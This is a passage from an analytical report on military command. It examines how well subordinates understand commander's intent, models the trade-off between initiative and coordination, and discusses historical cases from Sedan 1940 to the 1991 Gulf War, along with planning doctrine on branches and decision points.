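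The stricter figure is probably too strict, because it excludes officers who found a different way to the same result. Mission command is meant to allow this, and *ADP 6-0* ranks agreement on the outcome above agreement on the method. The accidental matches should still be excluded, since an officer who misreads the situation is unlikely to match the commander's intent the next time. Removing only those leaves 14 matches out of 32, or 44 per cent, which seems the fairest figure.

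The officers whose answers matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before moving. Most of the others never mentioned the intent. Some had trouble with tactics. One wanted to shift his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank as it moved. A few put off acting until they knew more, and some overlooked information they had about the enemy. Others kept to their assigned mission although an event in a neighbouring area was endangering the whole battalion's purpose. Sometimes the two commanders attached different meanings to a term such as "delay".

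Many of these mistakes had little to do with the wording of the intent. A perfect statement would not have helped an officer who didn't look at it, or one who misjudged how long it takes to move a company. Shattuck noted that army schools gave officers practice in writing intent statements but almost none in interpreting them. Interpreting is arguably harder, because people turn to the statement only after the battle has departed from what the commander pictured when he wrote it.

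The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that longer service improved the match. This counts against the theory that subordinates understand intent mainly because they know their commander, but it doesn't refute it. Two people can work together for a year without ever discussing what to do if a plan fails, and a sample of sixteen officers would reveal only a strong effect.

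The sample also limits the main result. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, true rates from about 36 to 69 per cent would fit 17 matches reasonably well, and rates from about 20 to 52 per cent would fit 11. The uncertainty is wider than that because each officer answered twice and four officers shared each statement. Shattuck also chose moments when the plan no longer gave usable guidance, so the figures don't describe ordinary operations. He did not compare these officers with others who had a detailed order, or with others who had no statement of intent. Even two experienced battalion commanders might agree with each other only 60 per cent of the time, and a company commander who disagreed with his superior may sometimes have had the better idea.

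*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* did compare kinds of statement in a later experiment. People in a simulated law enforcement task ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers measured shared understanding by how closely a subordinate's ranking matched the commander's. Some statements of intent prescribed which actions the commander preferred. Others gave the values by which to rank them; a police chief, for example, might put the safety of bystanders above making an arrest. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced more agreement. That favours a sentence like the division commander's last one, about a third of the division tonight, over a longer list of tasks. However, the experiment only simulated police work, and ranking options is easier than inventing them.

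### Through two echelons

An army has to pass a commander's intent through more than one level. If each officer understands the one above 53 per cent of the time, intent passes correctly from division to brigade and then to battalion about 28 per cent of the time (0.53 × 0.53). If each understands 34 per cent of the time, the figure is about 12 per cent. With a third level, the two figures would fall to about 15 and 4 per cent.

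If those figures described real armies, hardly any large operation would survive a surprise. The multiplication assumes, first, that misunderstandings at different levels are independent, but the clarity of a statement tends to affect everyone who reads it. Suppose half of a division's statements are clear, and officers at each level understand the clear ones 80 per cent of the time and the muddled ones 26 per cent of the time. The average is still 53 per cent, but both levels now understand the statement in about 35 per cent of cases instead of 28.

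The calculation also assumes that each person hears the order only from the person directly above. The rule about two echelons exists partly to prevent this. The battalion commander can read what the division commander wrote, so she has a chance of understanding it even if the brigade commander hasn't. If each had an independent 53 per cent chance of understanding it, at least one of them would be right 78 per cent of the time. That helps only if they notice that they disagree and find out why, and the simple multiplication leaves out any such correction.

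### Saying it back

Armies catch misunderstandings with the backbrief, in which a subordinate tells the commander how he understands his task and plans to carry it out. *ADP 6-0* reproduces an early example, an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864 General Ulysses S. Grant asked General William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but wanted to see his plan as soon as possible. Sherman sent it on 10 April, explaining that he would not let side issues distract him and would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union army. Grant could tell from this reply that Sherman understood how his campaign supported the others, which a simple acknowledgement would not have shown.

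The U.S. Marine Corps teaches a similar step called the confirmation brief. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that subordinates tell him how they understand his intent, their tasks and purposes, and how their missions relate to one another. He and his staff then look for gaps and for conflicts between a subordinate's plan and his own. In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, a former battalion commander in Iraq recommends the same practice to business executives.

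Nobody seems to have measured what share of misunderstandings a backbrief catches. The table shows how much it would matter if the superior found and corrected a given share of them at each level.

| Misunderstandings corrected | Right after two levels, starting from 53% | Right after two levels, starting from 34% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 12% |
| Half | 59% | 45% |
| Four in five | 82% | 75% |

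Catching half of the errors roughly doubles the better figure and nearly quadruples the worse one. The starting rate matters much less with good checking, so an army might gain more by listening to its subordinates than by refining its statements of intent.

But the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had already briefed their orders back and still matched their superiors only about half the time. Presumably the briefings covered what the companies would do if events went to plan, while the situation reports described events that didn't. A backbrief may also show that two people agree without binding either of them. Moltke approved the Sixth Army's written account of its task in August 1914, and two weeks later the army attacked anyway.

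Shattuck therefore proposed that battalions rehearse for unexpected situations. The executive officer, who is the battalion's second-in-command, would write three to five reports in which the mission has become impossible or has succeeded too early. The commander would be videotaped reasoning aloud about what each subordinate should do in response. The subordinates would do the same without hearing him, and then they would all watch the tapes and look for where their reasoning differed. Shattuck expected dramatic improvement but gave no figures for it.

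*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) later tested a simpler version of the idea, using a pocket-sized folding card that guides a leader through a scenario and a series of "what if" questions. The study involved 166 soldiers in 49 small teams, and each leader discussed at least two scenarios with the team for 45 to 75 minutes. Subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly more closely after the training than before, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

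Orvis and colleagues had no control group, so the improvement may have come partly from answering similar questions twice, or from an hour of conversation on any subject. The researchers had formed some of the teams at random that day from captains on a course, and people who start as strangers have the most to learn about one another. The study also didn't test whether the soldiers made better decisions in an exercise. Still, it suggests that an hour of talk can bring people's thinking closer to their leader's, which casts some doubt on the idea that implicit intent takes years to build. While designing the card, the researchers noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" question after another without discussing why an answer was right or wrong. The card tells them to take one question at a time and ask for the reasoning.

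Even if subordinates discuss the intent thoroughly before a battle, their understanding will be out of date if the commander changes his mind during it. If the enemy's army leaves by another road at noon and no one sends a revised intent, a battalion commander who understood the division's original intent perfectly will spend the afternoon moving her tanks to the wrong place. Swift expected commanders to keep their intentions up to date, partly through staff officers posted at key points who could issue orders in their name. Patterson complained that by 1993 the Army treated intent as something a commander wrote once, at the start, and made no provision for revising it.

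## When does initiative break coordination?

A subordinate can understand a commander's intent perfectly and still harm the operation, because other units are acting on the same intent. Two battalions that lose their bridges may both head for the same ford, even though the division commander would have approved either move on its own.

Ryan cites a warning from Peter Senge, a writer on management, that people who decide locally often fail to see how their choices affect others elsewhere. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) describes a similar trade-off in organisations generally. Employees can adapt their work to what they find, but the organisation must then communicate better and specialise less to stay coordinated. Or they can follow an agreed plan, which coordinates them without communication.

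Whether an army should favor initiative or coordination depends on how much its units need one another and how quickly headquarters can learn what is happening to them. A small model makes this relationship precise.

### Two battalions and a headquarters

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams in the 1950s, in works including *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). *Incentives in Teams* describes a team as a group of people who share an objective but have different information. The problem is to choose rules for what they should observe, tell one another and do. In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow points out that the need for decentralisation rests on the assumption that passing on information takes resources. If it took none, everyone could send everything to the centre.

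The model below follows this tradition, but it is this report's own illustration and uses no army data. It is a "quadratic team", which Kriebel defines in *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions* (1968) as a team whose objective is a quadratic function of actions and circumstances.

Two battalions have to cross the river, and each chooses how many hours before or after the scheduled time to start. Call their choices a1 and a2. The best time for each battalion considered alone, given the current, the enemy and the state of its boats, is t1 or t2. These local conditions are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of v, so the schedule is right on average but usually wrong on the day. The loss is:

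(a1 − t1)^2 + (a2 − t2)^2 + d(a1 − a2)^2

The first two terms penalize each battalion for crossing at a bad time for its own stretch of river. The last term penalizes crossing at different times, when neither battalion can cover the other. The weight d sets how much that matters.

Under a **fixed plan**, both battalions cross on schedule, so a1 and a2 are 0 and the last term disappears. The averages of t1^2 and t2^2 are both v, so the expected loss is 2v. Every other result below is in units of 2v, so the fixed plan's loss is 1.

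If each battalion **looks only to its own situation**, it crosses at its own best time. The first two terms disappear, and the average of (t1 − t2)^2 is 2v, so the loss is d. This is better than the plan if d is below 1 and worse if d is above 1.

Under disciplined initiative, each battalion moves only a fraction k of the way towards its own best time, to stay closer to the other. This leaves a share 1 − k of its own problem unsolved, but the gap between the battalions is only k times what it would be if both moved all the way. The loss is (1 − k)^2 + dk^2, where d measures how much the battalions depend on each other. It is lowest when k = 1/(1 + d). The loss is then d/(1 + d), which is always less than the loss from not moving at all (1) or from moving all the way (d). If d is 1, a battalion that would like to wait two hours waits one. To choose k, a battalion needs to know d but not what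 its neighbour is doing.

Suppose first that headquarters knows both t1 and t2. Moving both battalions' crossing times by the same amount does not change the gap between them, so headquarters can set the average crossing time to the average of their best times. It then only has to choose the gap. Let D be the difference between their best times and A the difference between their actual times. Each battalion then crosses (D − A)/2 away from its best time, and the total loss is (D − A)^2/2 + dA^2. This is lowest when A = D/(1 + 2d), where it equals dD^2/(1 + 2d). Since the average of D^2 is 2v, headquarters scores d/(1 + 2d).

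Real reports are late and garbled. Let r be the correlation between what they describe and conditions when the order takes effect. If everything is normally distributed, headquarters can predict a share r^2 of the variance and knows nothing about the rest. It handles the predictable share at a cost of d/(1 + 2d) and does no better than the fixed plan on the remainder, so its loss is r^2 × d/(1 + 2d) + (1 − r^2), or:

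1 − r^2(1 + d)/(1 + 2d)

Setting this against d/(1 + d) shows that the centre beats disciplined initiative when r^2 is greater than (1 + 2d)/(1 + d)^2.

| Weight on coordination (d) | Fixed plan | Own situation only | Disciplined initiative | Centre with perfect reports | Centre beats disciplined initiative if r^2 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
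| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Battalions that hardly need each other benefit from asking headquarters only if it is almost perfectly informed, but even rather poor reports are enough when they need each other badly. The bottom row also partly supports officers who distrust initiative, since battalions that attend only to their own situation do four times worse there than if they had followed an outdated plan.

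Suppose the correlation r falls by a tenth every hour. Then r^2 drops below 0.96 after 12 minutes, below 0.75 after about 80 minutes, and below 0.36 after nearly five hours. It took an hour and three quarters for news of the blown bridge to reach the division and for an order to come back. With these invented figures, the division should leave the decision to the battalions if d is 0.25 or 1, and make it for them if d is 4.

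### What the model leaves out

In the model, the battalions never communicate and they face independent conditions. If they could instantly exchange accurate reports, they could work out the centre's best answer themselves and score d/(1 + 2d) without a headquarters. If the same rain delayed both, so that t1 and t2 had a correlation of c, the loss from each battalion considering only its own situation would fall from d to d(1 − c), because the two would drift in the same direction.

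Both battalions are also assumed to want the same thing and to know how much they depend on each other. The first assumption doesn't fit the ambitious generals Marco Sigg described, who ignored the intent of their orders. The second arguably doesn't fit Kluck, who in 1914 marched ahead as though Bülow's army could look after itself.

Squared losses suit delays better than friendly fire. A battalion that crosses two hours late may well be about four times as badly off as one that crosses an hour late, but a friendly shell either hits somebody or doesn't. The model also leaves out the enemy, who would look for gaps in coordination.

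Headquarters can also make some decisions and leave the rest to subordinates. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a case in which a manager with full information allocates the resources and each local manager decides the rest from local information. Armies often allocate artillery, aircraft and bridging equipment in a similar way.

No historian can measure d or r for a real battle, but it is often possible to tell whether they were high or low.

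### Israel in 1956 and 1967

In the 1950s the Israel Defense Forces adopted German tactical doctrine and delegated even more than the Germans had. During the Sinai campaign against Egypt in the autumn of 1956, Israeli brigades operated almost independently, with little more than a mission and the commander's intent. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020), an article by a U.S. Army officer who taught at the Army's staff college, reports that some brigades succeeded and others failed. They did not support one another, and they often fired on their own side.

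Israel still won quickly, overrunning most of the Sinai in nine days. Time puts its losses at 172 dead. Because the fighting was small in scale, it is hard to say how much harm the lack of coordination did.

Senior officers also had trouble holding their subordinates back. Ariel Sharon, who commanded paratroopers near the Mitla Pass, had orders not to advance. A visiting staff officer then allowed him to send a patrol, provided he did not get entangled in fighting. According to Weapons and Warfare, Sharon's "patrol" included three tanks and more than a dozen half-tracks, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood his instructions.

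After the war, Israeli commanders concluded that the brigades had been too independent. In 1967 division commanders made sure that their brigades supported one another, and the headquarters above them coordinated when and where the divisions acted so that each helped the others. Lythgoe attributes much of Israel's victory that year to this change.

Sharon, now commanding a division, ran a tightly controlled attack on the Egyptian strongpoint of Umm Qatef, near the crossroads of Abu Ageila. Weapons and Warfare's *Conquest of Sinai. 7–8 June 1967* recounts that helicopters landed a parachute battalion behind the Egyptian guns exactly on time. The paratroopers stormed the batteries while tanks broke in from another side, and the infantry used coloured lights to show the tank crews how far they had advanced. In a night attack like this, d is very high, because paratroopers who land beside enemy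 guns two hours early will probably be killed before anyone joins them.

On the coast road to El Arish, General Israel Tal's division met one surprise after another and improvised until its advance only vaguely resembled the plan. Tal's columns presumably depended less on exact timing, so improvising disrupted them less. Comparing the two divisions in the same week gives better evidence for the trade-off than comparing 1956 with 1967, because much else changed between those years.

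In *Key To The Sinai*, Gawrych says the first battle for Abu Ageila, in 1956, was difficult and brought heavy losses partly because Israel's alliance with Britain and France constrained its operations. He credits success in the second battle to a brilliant plan as well as effective command. Israel was still delegating by then. *The rise and decline of 'optional control' in the IDF* reports that military analysts called the army's system "optional control" and considered it decentralised throughout the army's first decades. The Israelis seem to have added coordination between brigades while leaving their commanders a good deal of freedom.

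### The Meuse crossing at Sedan

In May 1940, General Heinz Guderian's three panzer divisions broke the French line by crossing the Meuse at Sedan. Admirers of German initiative often cite the crossing, but it needed close coordination. Infantry in rubber boats had to reach the water just after the bombers and artillery had finished attacking the bunkers on the far bank, and engineers had to follow at once with a bridge for the tanks.

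*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study of six battles for the research organisation RAND, reports that Guderian's corps had spent nearly five months rehearsing. Guderian still spent the morning of 13 May visiting his division commanders to make sure they understood his aims. Lythgoe adds that the corps and its divisions issued detailed written orders, and that the 1st Panzer Division's included a timetable for artillery fire. Lower down, orders could be much shorter because everybody had practised what they left out. Breach Bang Clear, a military blog, quotes one regiment's order in full: "Act in accordance with War Game 'Koblenz.' Execute at 1600 hours today."

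The boats for one regiment arrived without the engineers who were meant to operate them. Its commander, Hermann Balck, had trained his infantry to use them, so they crossed without help. Balck changed the method but kept to the schedule, which is the most useful kind of initiative when many other units depend on the timing.

By that night the 1st Panzer Division had broken through in the centre, but French troops had held up the divisions on either side. General Friedrich Kirchner, who commanded the 1st, pushed on without orders. Guderian approved of this in principle, but it left Kirchner at the end of a narrow corridor with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. On the morning of the 14th, reconnaissance found French tanks massing, and Guderian hurried back to the crossing and ordered a tank regiment across. The Germans reached a vital ridge only just before the French.

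Kirchner's initiative worked because Guderian, his superior, quickly reorganised the corps around it. Guderian could do so because he had crossed the river himself and his information was only minutes old. If the French had reached the ridge first, historians might now compare Kirchner's decision to Steinmetz's unauthorised advance on Spicheren, which spoiled Moltke's plan in 1870.

Guderian was less willing to coordinate when his own superior asked him to. General Ewald von Kleist, worried about the flanks, ordered him to stop at the bridgehead. Guderian refused, and after a lively argument on the telephone Kleist let him continue for another twenty-four hours. Builder and colleagues note that the French had expected the Germans to pause at the river for several days, perhaps a week, and were bringing up eleven more divisions between 14 and 21 May. Kleist's caution was reasonable, since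 a halt would have made the German flanks safer, but Guderian was probably right to refuse because it would also have given the French the time they were counting on.

### Both at once in American doctrine

The U.S. Army wanted both initiative and synchronization. Its 1980s doctrine, AirLand Battle, responded to the problem of a Soviet offensive and, according to the Army's *AirLand battle emerges*, emphasised attacking throughout the depth of the battlefield. The Army's *FM 100-5 Operations* (1982) built the doctrine on initiative, depth, agility and synchronization. Subordinates were to depart from the expected course of battle "without hesitation" if they saw a chance to help the larger force, but every action had to flow from the higher commander's concept, and there could be "no waste".

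Colonel John Boyd, a retired Air Force officer who influenced the doctrine, praised the other three components but thought synchronization contradicted them. "You synchronize watches, not people," he said. Units that have to stay together move at the pace of the slowest, so the faster ones miss opportunities.

Under the manual, the commander named one unit as the main effort, gave it the most important job and told all the others to support it. Units therefore knew who should give way. If two battalions reached the same ford, the one making the main effort crossed and the other covered it, even if they had not spoken to headquarters for hours. The commander could name a new main effort if the first unit got stuck or another unexpectedly broke through. Mission orders also had to state any limits that coordination required. A subordinate whose orders no longer fitted the situation was to propose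 an alternative or, if that was impossible, act as the commander would have wanted and report as soon as possible.

This compromise is sensible and addresses part of Boyd's objection, but it does not settle how far ahead the main effort may go before its supporting units lose contact with it.

### VII Corps in 1991

The argument over AirLand Battle became bitter after the Gulf War. In February 1991 Lieutenant General Frederick Franks's VII Corps, which grew to five divisions, had to swing round from the west and destroy Iraq's Republican Guard, but much of the Guard escaped.

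In a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Colonel James Burton, another military reformer, blamed synchronization for letting much of the Guard escape. Franks stopped overnight after breaching the first Iraqi lines because he had not practised breaching at night, feared that some units would get too far ahead, and worried that Iraqi tanks left behind might attack his fuel convoys. He wanted to hit the Guard with a "three-division fist". Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, slowed the faster 24th Division on Franks's flank for two days to keep it from getting too far in front. Burton estimated that up to four and a half of the Guard's seven divisions got away, because the attack pushed them back into Iraq instead of cutting them off.

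Swain (1993), the Third Army's historian, replied two months later that Burton had misread the orders. VII Corps had to destroy the Republican Guard "in zone", meaning within its assigned area. The main armoured division that escaped, the Hammurabi, had moved into the 24th Division's zone while VII Corps was fighting other Iraqis further west. Catching it was therefore a job for the neighbouring corps or for a headquarters above both corps. Swain also saw little evidence that the limit on the 24th Division's advance had slowed it.

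Zones are a common way to make d smaller. If each unit stays on its own ground, its neighbours can ignore most of what it does. But as the Hammurabi Division's escape shows, an enemy who crosses the boundary becomes another unit's responsibility, and that unit may be busy or far away.

The two men also disagreed about friendly fire, which caused almost a quarter of American casualties and destroyed seven of the nine M1A1 tanks lost in combat. All nine belonged to VII Corps, which had the most tanks and faced the most Iraqi armour. Burton argued that crews trained to keep in formation assume that any vehicle in the wrong place is hostile. Swain called it ludicrous to expect fewer such accidents from an unsynchronized attack, because thousands of weapons were converging on a narrowing area and could kill at ranges where their crews could not tell friend from foe. Swain's argument is stronger,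 since freer movement would have put more vehicles in unexpected places.

Burton's complaint about the overnight halt is harder to dismiss. An army that expects to fight day and night should practise breaching in the dark, and without that practice Franks had to choose between halting overnight and risking a breach in the dark. Neither Burton nor Swain was neutral, since Burton was promoting a book about the reformers' struggle with the Pentagon and Swain was an Army officer defending the Army.

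Stricter control from the top would probably not have helped. Swain counted seven headquarters between Schwarzkopf and the leading troops, and Schwarzkopf's picture of the front fell further behind events. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Escape*, his announcement on 27 February that "the gate is closed" on the Guard was wrong and increased the pressure for a ceasefire. But Builder and colleagues credit his command system with alerting him to events that led him to attack earlier than planned.

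Commanders between the centre and the individual units can also coordinate them. At each step up the chain of command, a commander sees more units but gets older reports about them. Franks was closer to the tanks than Schwarzkopf was, and his divisions badly needed to know where the others were, so under the model he had a reasonable case for coordinating them. Schwarzkopf had a much weaker case for directing them.

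### Lythgoe's cycle

Lythgoe argues that the shared understanding on which mission command relies has, like detailed orders, a "short half-life in combat". A commander and subordinates base it on a prediction of how the battle will go, which is no more likely to be right than the forecast behind a detailed order. As events depart from that prediction, each subordinate sees a different part of what has changed. They still agree about the purpose, but their ideas of what the others are doing to achieve it diverge.

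He aims this mainly at officers who want to decentralise as much as possible. He thinks they have misread the German tradition and forgotten that Moltke also warned against abandoning a settled plan without a pressing reason. At Kursk in 1943, German initiative achieved little against a Soviet defence that was ready for it.

Lythgoe also criticizes the U.S. Army's advice to balance freedom and control, because in practice it produces too much control. Commanders confuse risk with uncertainty. If a unit that passes a certain ridge will probably meet a counter-attack it cannot survive, it makes sense to limit its advance. If nobody knows what lies beyond the ridge, the unit needs more freedom, but nervous commanders give it less. Lythgoe suspects temperament contributes to this. Officers selected for the Army War College score lower than the public on openness to experience, a trait associated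 with taking risks, and those selected to command brigades score lower still.

He proposes that commanders alternate between central and local control in a continuous cycle:

1. The commander synchronizes the units, using only as much control as the operation needs. That may be a great deal for a breach or a helicopter assault.
2. The commander passes on the intent and orders, preferably face to face.
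3. Subordinates use their initiative to deal with whatever comes up.
4. They report what they have done and seen, and the commander uses the reports to synchronize the force again.

A small addition to the model suggests why this could work. Headquarters sends orders based on its latest reports and tells each battalion what it assumed about that battalion's situation. Each battalion then adjusts by the disciplined fraction, 1/(1 + d), of whatever has changed since. The loss becomes r^2 × d/(1 + 2d) + (1 − r^2) × d/(1 + d). If d is 1 and r^2 is 0.5, the loss is 0.42, compared with 0.50 for disciplined initiative alone and 0.67 for the centre alone. The combination is never worse than either. Its advantage over initiative alone shrinks as the latest orders age, so the commander has to keep renewing them.

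The idea is older than Lythgoe makes it sound. The 1982 manual already told subordinates to report their departures and commanders to reassess the battle and adjust their orders. Lythgoe concedes that commanders already do all four things and says the real change would be in attitudes. Junior officers would have to stop treating reports as micromanagement, and senior ones would have to base the next plan on their subordinates' initiative.

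He gives no measurements of how fast shared understanding decays, and the rate probably varies a lot. At Midway in June 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz stayed in Hawaii while his carriers kept radio silence. He had given his commanders a detailed plan based on excellent intelligence about the Japanese, and they won with almost no further instructions. Builder and colleagues remark that he could have gone on holiday once the carriers sailed. But few commanders know the enemy's plan as well as Nimitz did, and his commanders had only a few carriers to keep together.

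### The reply from the decentralisers

The best reply to Lythgoe is that coordination does not have to come from above. The Marine Corps Association's *Guderian and Synchronization* accepts that central control made the air support at the Meuse effective, but credits decentralised control with the manoeuvre there and the later race to the sea. It argues that commanders should synchronize during a campaign only when circumstances demand it.

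Subordinates can also use initiative to keep an operation coordinated. Ryan imagines a force that has to get through a minefield. One group will clear a lane, another will cover it with fire, and a third will attack through the gap. The enemy delays the clearing group, so the covering group starts clearing with what little equipment it has, and the assault group takes over the covering fire. Two groups have abandoned their assigned tasks, but the operation is better coordinated than if they had carried them out. They can do this only if they know one another's roles as well as the purpose of the operation.

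*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) offers some theoretical support for relying on neighbours. It models a company whose division managers have private information and care mainly about their own divisions. As the need to coordinate grows, the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters, so leaving decisions to them can be better even when coordination is extremely important. The comparison with battalion commanders is imperfect, partly because the model leaves out problems such as jammed radios. But officers also shade their reports to superiors, as the Sixth Army did in Lorraine in 1914, and they have good reason to be frank with a neighbouring unit whose guns might hit them.

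This reply seems right for small groups. Two battalions need one link between them, but ten need 45 if each keeps in touch with every other, and some commanders will be asleep or out of radio range. Larger groups also cannot easily agree on who gets something they all want. Two battalion commanders at the river can agree over the radio which of them will take the ford, but if eight others want the division's only floating bridge, the division commander will have to decide who gets it.

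## What is planning for if plans do not hold?

When ten battalions want the division's only floating bridge, the division commander can choose between them sooner if the bridge is already close to the river and his staff know how long it needs to reach each crossing. Somebody has to arrange this beforehand, as part of a plan that events will probably overtake. The elder Moltke and Dwight Eisenhower both spent much of their careers planning, and neither thought it was a waste of time, although famous remarks by each seem to dismiss such plans.

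### Moltke's dictum and Eisenhower's remark

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" is a paraphrase of Moltke's 1871 essay "On Strategy". In the translation reproduced by WIST, an online collection of quotations, Moltke wrote only that nobody can plan an operation "with any certainty" past the first clash with the enemy's main force, because victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows. He added that only a layman would expect a campaign to follow its original idea in every detail. Much can still be planned before the first battle, and Moltke's staff prepared railway movements so that every unit knew in advance how it would deploy.

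Moltke was also slow to drop a plan once he had one. In his history, *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, he describes 25 August 1870, when the German armies were marching west against a French army under Marshal MacMahon. A telegram reported that MacMahon was at Rheims and wanted to join Marshal Bazaine, whose army the Germans had trapped behind them in Metz. If this was true, the Germans would have to turn north. Moltke thought it a serious matter to exchange a settled plan for an unprepared one "without the most pressing necessity". Turning because of a rumour would disrupt the movement of baggage and reinforcements, and aimless marches might make the troops lose confidence in their commanders.

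At eleven that morning he therefore changed the direction of the advance only slightly, and sent cavalry to look for the French further north. He thought MacMahon was unlikely to do anything so risky, but that day he also drew up a table of marches to bring five corps together near the Meuse in three days if MacMahon did. That afternoon newspapers arrived with speeches from the French National Assembly demanding Bazaine's rescue, and another telegram reported that MacMahon had set out to help Bazaine. The king approved the turn before night, and the orders went out at once.

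The French changed course with less preparation. On 27 August MacMahon decided to retreat, but overnight the government in Paris ordered him to go on to Metz, and his troops had begun the retreat before his new orders reached them. On 29 August Prussian cavalry captured the officer carrying orders to one French corps, so the corps kept following its old ones. The Germans surprised it at Beaumont on 30 August while the men were eating.

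Moltke wrote as the victor, and may have made his decisions look tidier than they were. He turned his armies on the basis of newspapers and a telegram, before his cavalry had confirmed anything. But the march table took him little effort, and it let him act within hours. Lythgoe reconciles the dictum with the warning by tracing his own cycle of planning and action back to Moltke.

President Eisenhower made his remark on 14 November 1957 at a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilians who would take government posts in an emergency. The Eisenhower Library gives it as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", which he said he had heard long ago in the Army. Hely (2019), in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything*, summarises the story Eisenhower told first. Before the First World War, American officers trained with maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers decided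 the region was irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of somewhere in the United States, but a few years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine.

Eisenhower then advised his listeners to throw their plans out of the window when an emergency came and start again, but warned that people who had not been planning could not start "intelligently at least" (Shtar, *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*). According to WIST (2010), Richard Nixon later quoted him as saying that plans were "useless" in battle and planning "indispensable".

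Eisenhower's word "worthless" is too strong for most military plans. He was talking about emergencies, which are unexpected by definition, but a division commander usually knows which river he has to cross.

### How American doctrine prepares for change

Planners start with assumptions, which are things they do not know to be true but must treat as true to continue planning, such as that the road bridge will still be standing. A decision point is a time or place at which the commander expects to face a particular choice. A campaign-planning handbook from the U.S. Department of Defense has separate steps for identifying assumptions and for identifying decisions and decision points.

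A branch is an alternative prepared within the plan, to be used if a stated condition arises. A sequel is a prepared follow-on operation that the commander chooses according to how the current one ends. The sequel might be a pursuit if the division cuts the enemy's road, or a defence of the far bank if it gets across the river but cannot reach the road.

Staffs look for decision points by war-gaming. Some officers play the enemy, and the two sides work through an action, the reaction to it and the counteraction, noting where the commander would have to choose. The subordinate commanders then rehearse the plan together, often on a large model of the ground, and explain what their units will do at each stage. Once the operation starts, each staff section keeps a running estimate, a regularly updated judgement of whether its field, such as fuel or artillery, can still support the current operation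 and the next.

The commander also lists the information he most needs for his decisions, which American officers call the commander's critical information requirements. Sheen (2020), in *Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander’s Critical Information Requirements*, reports that the joint forces once used these requirements only to support well-defined decision points. Now the requirements should also help the commander understand a changing situation and redefine the problem. This is sensible, because a headquarters that collects only the answers to its prepared questions is likely to miss whatever its planners did not think of.

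Sequels require a staff to plan the next operation while fighting the current one. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) credits this habit, along with long combat experience, for the 9th Infantry Division's ability to turn its whole front from west to north in the Second World War. It also reports that today's division staffs struggle to find enough people for the groups that plan ahead, and that these groups don't fully understand their roles.

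### Two decisions at the river

Suppose the division's planners had doubted that the bridge would survive. Their plan might have contained these two decision points:

| | Where to cross | Which road to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by | 05:45, when the trucks with the floating bridge reach the last junction where they can change route | 13:00, when the first tanks across the river reach a fork |
| Assumption | The road bridge will be standing | The enemy will retreat by the main road |
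| Information needed | Can the bridge carry tanks? Are the banks firm at a second site to the north? | Which road are the enemy's supply columns using? |
| Who finds out | The leading company; engineers who scout the northern site before midnight | Drones; a patrol near the fork |
| If the assumption holds | Cross by the bridge | Cut the main road |
| Branch if it fails | Send the trucks north, move the artillery fire there and put infantry across in boats first | Turn the tanks north, cut the other road and tell every unit that the aim has changed |

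Planners set the time for each decision by working backwards. The commander has to know about the bridge by 05:45 because of the trucks, although nobody planned to cross until after six. When the enemy blows up the bridge at 05:10, a report that passes through every headquarters reaches the division at 05:55, ten minutes too late. The planners can work out this delay beforehand, so they give the leading company a code word to send straight to the division.

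A second code word starts the branch. If reporting, deciding and passing on the decision take five minutes each, the company has new orders at 05:25 instead of 06:55. The division is just as surprised by the explosion, but its staff wrote and checked the orders the day before.

If the bridge blows up at 05:50, however, the trucks will already have passed the junction. The commander could instead hold them at the junction until he is certain, but then they might block the road for the tanks.

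### Why branches cannot cover everything

The example has two possible outcomes at each of two decision points, so it has four paths. In general, b outcomes at each of n decision points give b^n paths. Three outcomes at each of five points give 3^5, or 243. A staff that spent two hours on each path would need 486 hours, or about twenty days of work around the clock.

The number is this large because it counts every possible sequence of events separately. If the right response at each point does not depend on what happened earlier, the staff need only 3 × 5 = 15 responses. Turning the tanks north at the fork is much the same manoeuvre whether they crossed by the road bridge or the floating one. But if the floating bridge is slower and only half the tanks are across by 13:00, the staff need a different response. They can save a lot of work by arranging for branches to rejoin, for example by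 having the tanks wait on the far bank until a set number have arrived.

Even a large set of branches may leave many cases uncovered. Suppose that at each of the five points the expected outcome has a 60 per cent chance, a second outcome 30 per cent and a third 10 per cent, independently of the other points. The operation then goes entirely as expected only 8 per cent of the time (0.6^5). If the staff prepare for the two likelier outcomes at every point, they cover 32 of the 243 paths and 59 per cent of cases (0.9^5). In the other 41 per cent, something happens that they have no branch for. These figures are optimistic, since they assume that the staff could list all the outcomes.

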